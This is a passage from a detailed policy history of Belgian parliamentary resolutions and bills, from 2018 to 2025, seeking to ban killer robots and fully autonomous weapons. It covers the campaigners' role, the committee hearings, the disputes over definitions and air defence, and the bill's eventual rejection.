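In the Dutch version, "fully automated" comes before both nouns (fully automated "killer robots" and armed drones), so it clearly applies to the robots and possibly to the drones. In the French version, the adjective comes at the end (*robots tueurs et drones armés totalement automatisés*), so it clearly applies to the drones. Only the Dutch version can be read literally as a call for Belgium to seek a ban on all armed drones, including those with a human pilot on the ground.

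The two versions agree if "fully automated" covers both robots and drones. Buysrogge read it that way in committee, where he spoke of "automated" armed drones. The difference is therefore more likely due to careless drafting than to a hidden compromise. The French version also dates the Oslo convention on cluster munitions to 2018 instead of 2008, a mistake that remained in the text through both votes.

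Still, the sponsors' concerns went beyond what they requested. In the preamble they cited a UN Human Rights Council resolution about civilians killed by remotely piloted aircraft, and in the explanatory note they mentioned drone operations in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Iraq, in which a person decides when to fire. Hellings complained that the majority was confusing two kinds of weapon. Hellings also asked whether the text was connected to the February 2018 decision by the Chamber's committee on army purchases to approve buying drones that can carry weapons, but Vandenput and Thiery record no answer.

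Under Buysrogge's interpretation, the government could still arm those drones as long as a person controlled them. Given the February decision, the governing parties probably did not mean to rule this out. An opponent of armed drones would therefore have found much less in the requests than the title suggested.

### The campaign's part in the result

PAX welcomed the vote as an important step towards an international ban and wrote that the resolution had passed "with unanimous consent". Nobody voted against it, but twelve members abstained, including the two who had written the proposal that PAX had asked the Chamber to adopt. PAX also described the resolution as a call to work towards a treaty, which fairly describes its purpose but goes beyond its wording.

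The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already presented the committee vote as evidence of growing support for treaty negotiations. Neither account includes a reaction from Pax Christi Vlaanderen or Vredesactie.

PAX claimed some of the credit, saying it had worked with Pax Christi Vlaanderen to get the resolution passed, but it gave no details of meetings, letters or drafts. The only specific contribution it attributed to Pax Christi Vlaanderen was publishing a recent poll in which more than 60% of Belgians supported a ban. This was probably the Ipsos poll that De Vriendt had cited in committee. If so, Pax Christi Vlaanderen gave the Greens one of their arguments. However, the governing parties did not mention the poll in their explanatory note, and there is no evidence that it changed their minds.

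PAX's role is better documented. It had testified at the hearing, and it now wrote that it also worked with the Belgian scientists who had called for a ban. There is no comparable evidence for Vredesactie.

The adopted text shows little of the campaign's influence. It omits the campaign's standard of meaningful human control, although the sponsors wrote in their explanatory note that people must remain closely involved in acts of war. The note cites the hearing and an international open letter signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but no peace organisation. The rival MR proposal shows more of the campaign's influence. In it, Miller and his colleagues credited Human Rights Watch, then the coalition's coordinator, and a Harvard law clinic with bringing the issue to international attention.

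Several other things help to explain the result. The governing parties left the definition to international talks and did not mention research, which avoided their two main objections to the Greens' text. They also risked little by supporting a ban, since they believed that the weapons did not exist yet, and a resolution would not bind the government. Belgium's record on landmines and cluster munitions, which the sponsors cited, made a ban look like continuing a national tradition.

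In February 2018 the German coalition parties had agreed to seek a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons without human control. On 5 July, between the two Belgian votes, the European Parliament called for urgent negotiations on an international ban. The next UN meeting on the subject was due at the end of August, so a vote before the summer gave Belgian diplomats a position to take to Geneva.

PAX's claim could still be true. The armed forces had not favoured a ban at the hearing, yet seven months later the governing parties asked for one on the army's own use of killer robots. The Greens, the scientists and PAX had all pressed for this, and their separate effects cannot be measured. The Greens' influence is the easiest to establish, because their proposal led to the hearing at which PAX spoke and was the text that the majority replaced. PAX and Pax Christi Vlaanderen probably helped to make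 a ban politically attractive, but the governing parties decided its scope and left out the ban on development and production that the campaign had wanted.

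## The attempts to pass a law, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 resolution asked the government never to deploy killer robots, but it did not change the Weapons Act. Members of the Chamber soon tried to amend the act to make the request binding. Judging by its number, the first bill, DOC 54 3494, came after the proposals of that summer. The defence committee rejected it within a year of the resolution, before the 2019 election.

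Kris Verduyckt, a Flemish socialist, tried again on 13 September 2019 with DOC 55 0322, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Verduyckt, 2019). He wanted to add killer robots to the Weapons Act's list of prohibited weapons, which already included anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. His bill covered the manufacture, trade and use of killer robots, including the two activities that Hellings and Top had missed in the resolution.

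*Rapport de la première lecture* (Ponthier, 2024) summarises the seven meetings at which the committee discussed the bill between May 2021 and April 2024. Annick Ponthier, the committee's rapporteur, sat for Vlaams Belang and opposed the bill. Verduyckt told his colleagues that Belgium would certainly not be the first country to use such weapons but would have to deal with them sooner or later. He said he had nothing against AI or scientific research.

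### Belgium takes the chair in Geneva

The bill reached the committee at a favourable time. Socialists and Greens had joined the federal government in 2020, and the coalition agreement of 30 September promised that Belgium would take the initiative on rules for fully autonomous weapons and seek an international ban. On 15 April 2021 Belgium also took the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses these weapons. Defossé (2021) wrote in *relative à un traité international interdisant les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* that Belgium had already proposed a guiding principle on human-machine interaction, which he considered the cornerstone of any future rules.

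The op-ed that Vredesactie and Pax Christi Vlaanderen co-signed appeared in May 2021, a day before the committee first discussed Verduyckt's bill. GRIP's *Interdire les robots tueurs avant qu'il soit trop tard* (2021) describes the coalition agreement's promise as a first among NATO countries and cites a recent poll in which 66% of Belgians opposed the use of killer robots. The signatories asked only for a treaty and did not mention the bill, so their priority that spring was evidently the Geneva talks.

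Guillaume Defossé's proposal for a resolution, DOC 55 2087, followed on 23 June. It dealt with the treaty. Defossé also supported Verduyckt's bill, which dealt with Belgian law. He considered his proposal more ambitious than the 2018 resolution and wanted Belgium to negotiate for the widest possible definition. Peter Buysrogge of N-VA preferred this approach to the bill. The text was still a proposal in April 2024, when members referred to it during the debate on Verduyckt's bill.

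Major Dirk Naessens, a member of the Belgian negotiating team, told the committee that the Belgian chair had put forward a text in September 2021. It described autonomous weapons by their characteristics, combined prohibitions with positive obligations, and included a paragraph on ethics. Reactions were mixed, and the chair was revising the text for a last session in December.

Naessens thought the CCW had an advantage because the states able to build these weapons take part and have to agree. The op-ed's signatories, however, complained that more than six years of talks had produced almost nothing because the military powers did not want a ban. As chair, Belgium could draft a compromise but could not make those states accept it.

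### The hearing of 10 November 2021

The committee held one hearing on both Verduyckt's bill and Defossé's resolution, with six witnesses. Daan Kayser of PAX and Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 spoke for the coalition. Neither Vredesactie nor Pax Christi Vlaanderen testified, though Pax Christi Vlaanderen lobbied members that year. The coalition's visit to Belgium that month was also connected with the Ypres Peace Prize, which it had won in 2020.

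Frédéric Casier and Laura De Grève of the Belgian Red Cross argued that applying the laws of war requires a human being. Civilians may be attacked only while they take part in the fighting, and soldiers who surrender may no longer be attacked. A house can become a military target when troops use it and a civilian building again after they leave. Someone must therefore keep judging the situation between the decision to attack and the attack itself, and call off the attack if necessary.

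They argued that a weapon cannot do this by matching sensor data with a general target profile. Its user cannot do it either, because he does not know which target the weapon will hit or when. The first point depends on what machines can do, and AI has improved a great deal since 2021. The second applies however capable the weapon is, because its user still does not know the details of the particular attack.

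The Red Cross wanted much the same prohibitions and restrictions as Minor, and suggested that states might also limit the permitted weapons to places without civilians. It encouraged members to use its definition in Belgian law. It mainly wanted international rules but welcomed the work on a national framework.

Maaike Verbruggen, an arms control specialist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more concerned about how soldiers and machines work together. An algorithm trained on footage from Afghanistan and Iraq may fail at the North Pole, and because no one knows exactly how it produces its results, soldiers can trust it too much or too little. She cited the American sailors who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding a computer that had identified it as civilian, and the Patriot air defence crews who later shot down friendly aircraft because they believed the computer's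 mistaken identification. Her examples are awkward for both sides, because they show that human control can make things worse and that automatic air defence, which opponents of the bill most wanted to protect, has already killed the wrong people.

Ponthier and Buysrogge asked whether machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Kayser accepted that autonomous weapons can be very precise, but said that precision is no use against the wrong target. The Red Cross objected to comparing machines with soldiers. In its view, the choice was between a person who uses a weapon against a target they have picked and a person who activates a weapon without knowing what it will attack. This correction is fair, because humans are involved in both cases, but it does not settle which would kill fewer civilians.

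Naessens insisted that commanders would always be responsible for the weapons they deploy, but he limited this to effects they can reasonably foresee. Defossé objected that a commander who does not fully understand the algorithm can never foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, so no one could hold him responsible. The Red Cross added that a war crime normally requires intent, which a machine cannot have and which would be hard to prove against a programmer or operator. Naessens could reply that a commander should not use a weapon he does not understand, but that would be a reason for a rule against such weapons, which is close to what the campaign wanted.

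### What the army was willing to ban

Naessens disliked the term "killer robots", which he thought had no precise legal meaning. In Geneva, Belgium instead distinguished between autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Its description of an autonomous weapon was close to the Red Cross definition. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one "designed to operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control". Belgium wanted to regulate autonomous weapons and ban fully autonomous ones.

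This was an advance on 2017, when Nicolas Lange had told the committee that the armed forces did not favour a ban. But the ban would still not have required them to give up anything. Naessens said that everyone agreed such weapons did not exist, and that armies did not want them because they would be unpredictable and unreliable. He also considered them already illegal. Verduyckt wondered what the talks in Geneva were for if the law had no gaps.

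These categories also affect how far Belgium has complied with the 2018 resolution. The first request, to take part in the UN talks, is the easiest to check, and Belgium did more than the Chamber had asked by chairing them. The second, to campaign for a worldwide ban on use, became government policy in 2020, though Belgian diplomats applied it to a category of weapon that no army wanted. Belgium can hardly violate the third, never to deploy killer robots, as long as the Defence ministry uses the same category. For example, a loitering munition that finds its own target would not count as a killer robot if an officer had ordered its launch.

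Naessens thought a ban by Belgium alone made little sense. Jasper Pillen of Open Vld also preferred an international ban, and Buysrogge did not want Belgium's rules to be stricter than those of other countries. Kayser told them that Belgium would be the first country to introduce a ban. He said Belgium's earlier work had moved Norway, Austria, Finland, Ireland and Switzerland towards a treaty. As a campaigner, he had reason to flatter his hosts, and he did not explain how Belgium had influenced each country.

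### A new definition

Verduyckt and his co-sponsors spent the following years revising the bill. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Amendements* (2023) date from 8 March 2023, and a second set of amendments refined them. The sponsors replaced "killer robots" with "fully autonomous weapon systems" and dropped the word "lethal", which Verduyckt said brought the text into line with current international thinking. At the hearing, the Red Cross had asked for a definition that also covered harm other than death. Without the word "lethal", the ban could also cover a robot that fires rubber bullets at demonstrators.

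The committee voted on 17 April 2024 and adopted the new definition by 9 votes to 4. In the text printed as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Articles adoptés en première lecture* (2024), a weapon is fully autonomous if it can do two things without human control:

- select, search for, identify or detect a human target, or a target with a person in it;
- attack that person or target.

The committee added these weapons to the list of prohibited weapons, also by 9 votes to 4. It amended article 27 of the Weapons Act to match, by 8 votes to 4.

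This definition was much clearer than anything in the 2018 resolution, but it differed from the campaign's demands in two ways. Verduyckt had told the committee that the lack of *meaningful* human control was crucial, yet the adopted text says only "human control". A manufacturer could argue that an operator who watches a screen and presses a button every time provides human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio had warned against this kind of formal control in 2017.

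The definition also merged the two bans that Minor had wanted to keep separate. The Belgian text would have banned a weapon only if it both targeted people and lacked human control. For example, an uncontrollable system that attacked only unoccupied objects would have remained legal. In another respect the text went further than Minor's, because a target "with a person in it" includes a crewed tank or fighter aircraft.

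### The dispute over air defence

Buysrogge, who now chaired the committee, announced that N-VA would vote against. He said that technology and circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2018. He argued that Belgium now had to invest in autonomous defensive systems to protect human lives, such as automatic air defence, in which AI performs better than people, and that a binding law could hold back their development. He still wanted Belgium to lead internationally.

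Verduyckt found this contradictory. He answered that the bill covered only offensive weapons aimed at people, not defensive ones. Buysrogge replied that the two are often very hard to tell apart.

The witnesses of 2021 supported Buysrogge on this point. Kayser had said that a defensive system can quickly become an offensive one, Naessens had called the boundary blurred, and Minor had advised against using the distinction at all. But the bill did not depend on the distinction. The adopted definition uses neither word and is based on who or what the weapon attacks. Hendrik Bogaert of CD&V, who supported the bill, saw this more clearly than Verduyckt and said the relevant difference was between material and human targets.

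Bogaert's test answers much of the objection. Missiles and unmanned drones have nobody in them, so a system that could attack only these would have remained legal, as would the automatic gun on Belgian frigates if it could fire only at missiles. But the bill would have banned an air defence system that autonomously shoots down crewed bombers, even if Belgium used it only to protect a city. A system that can attack both missiles and crewed aircraft would probably also have been illegal, since the definition covers what a weapon *can* do. Buysrogge was therefore right that the bill affected air defence, but wrong to treat all air defence alike. The sponsors could have made an exception for attacks on crewed military aircraft, though Verbruggen's examples show why that would be risky.

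### The second reading

Darya Safai of N-VA then requested a second reading, as the Chamber's rules allow. This meant the committee had to debate and vote on the bill again before it could go to the full Chamber. On 2 May 2024, her party tabled amendments for the second reading.

In *Amendements*, Francken, Buysrogge and Safai (2024) proposed to ban only fully autonomous weapons that fail to respect distinction and proportionality. To be banned, such a weapon would also have to be unreliable, be unable to tell civilian from military targets, have effects that could not be contained, or cause unnecessary suffering. They removed targets "where a human is located" so that the law would not spare tanks, artillery and fighter aircraft. They also wanted to replace "control" with "supervision", which they found easier to understand. Finally, they wanted to take detection and identification out of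 the definition, because AI could reduce casualties there. This last worry was unnecessary because the adopted text covered only weapons that could also attack without human control. A system that detected targets for a human operator remained legal.

The amendments would have changed the bill's purpose. International law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or that cause unnecessary suffering, so the amended ban would have added little. Francken and colleagues also proposed that military use require a way to verify that the weapons comply with the law and a clear chain of legal responsibility from design to use. These are sensible safeguards for weapons that the Belgian army would deploy, but six years earlier Buysrogge had been the main sponsor of a resolution asking the army never to deploy them.

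The Brussels Times reported that N-VA's request for a second reading prevented a vote before the Chamber dissolved for the election of June 2024. The bill then lapsed. Nine votes in committee did not guarantee a majority in the full Chamber, but because of the delay, it never had to decide.

### Rejection in 2025

The Greens reintroduced the proposed ban in the new parliament as DOC 56 0095. Aerts and Maouane's *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* again sought to amend the Weapons Act, but the word "lethal" had returned to the title. The committee requested written opinions from bodies including the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, the Chief of Defence and the Council of State. The *Avis du Conseil d'État*, from the Belgian Council of State, which advises on draft laws, is dated 13 November 2024. After reading the opinions, Staf Aerts tabled amendments to remove "lethal" again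 and adopt a definition closer to that of the Red Cross.

The war in Ukraine now dominated the debate, as *Rapport* (Ponthier, 2025) records. Theo Francken of N-VA, who became defence minister in February 2025, said that Ukraine needed these weapons to win and that nothing restrained Russia from using them. He called a complete ban on research and development unrealistic and noted that the Belgian arms manufacturer FN Herstal was fully engaged in this field. Nawal Farih of CD&V opposed weapons that kill people without human intervention, but said that a Belgian ban would not stop other countries and that Belgium must be able to fight on equal terms. Speaking for Vlaams Belang, Ponthier argued that if Belgium renounced these weapons, enemies would build even more of them to exploit the advantage.

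Aerts asked whether his colleagues would reason the same way if Russia used chemical weapons. The comparison shows that an enemy's conduct does not by itself justify copying it, but it does not settle whether an army without autonomous weapons would lose to one that has them. Aerts could also have argued that a ban limited to attacks on people would still have let Belgium defend itself automatically against missiles and drones, which was much of what Buysrogge had asked for a year earlier.

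Aerts also quoted unexpected support from the Chief of Defence: "In that sense, I am in favour of a ban on autonomous weapon systems." The qualifier "in that sense" is important because the Defence ministry had previously supported a ban only on weapons outside any chain of command. Christophe Lacroix, a French-speaking socialist, cited an opinion of the French defence ministry's ethics committee that weapons which leave the decision to AI violate the French constitution, and wondered whether the same was true in Belgium. Kjell Vander Elst of Open Vld replied that Belgium had its own ethics council for defence, but did not answer Lacroix's question.

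On 26 March 2025 the committee rejected the amendments and every article of substance by 12 votes to 4. Aerts repeatedly asked the governing parties to explain their vote, but they did not answer. Ponthier does not list who voted which way, but the twelve votes probably came from the five governing parties, which held nine seats, Vlaams Belang, which held two, and Open Vld, which held one. Verduyckt's party, Vooruit, was one of the governing parties, so its member almost certainly voted against a bill that largely repeated Verduyckt's own. Alain Yzermans had said earlier in the debate that Vooruit viewed the bill favourably, but he had also called for pragmatism and an international ban.

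The change since April 2024 probably had other causes besides the war in Ukraine, which was already in its third year by then. N-VA had since moved from opposition into government, in coalition with Vooruit and CD&V, which had both supported the ban.

### Armed drones and the talks in Geneva

The Greens also continued to work on armed drones. Staf Aerts proposed amendments to a separate text, asking that the rules for using such drones take account of bad weather, moving targets and hostile airspace. He cited advice from "Pax Christi" that even in tests only half of the weapons would land within their expected margin of error. That figure is probably of little use for judging accuracy, because engineers commonly define the margin as the distance within which half the shots fall. It is unclear from the name whether the advice came from Pax Christi Vlaanderen. In his reasoning, Aerts also accepted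 that Belgium might use armed drones and addressed the conditions for their use.

The campaign for a treaty had not yet succeeded either. PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025) contains a statement that Roos Boer of PAX delivered to the Group of Governmental Experts for Stop Killer Robots on 3 September 2025. After more than ten years of discussions, PAX was still calling on states to start negotiating a treaty that requires human control over the use of force.
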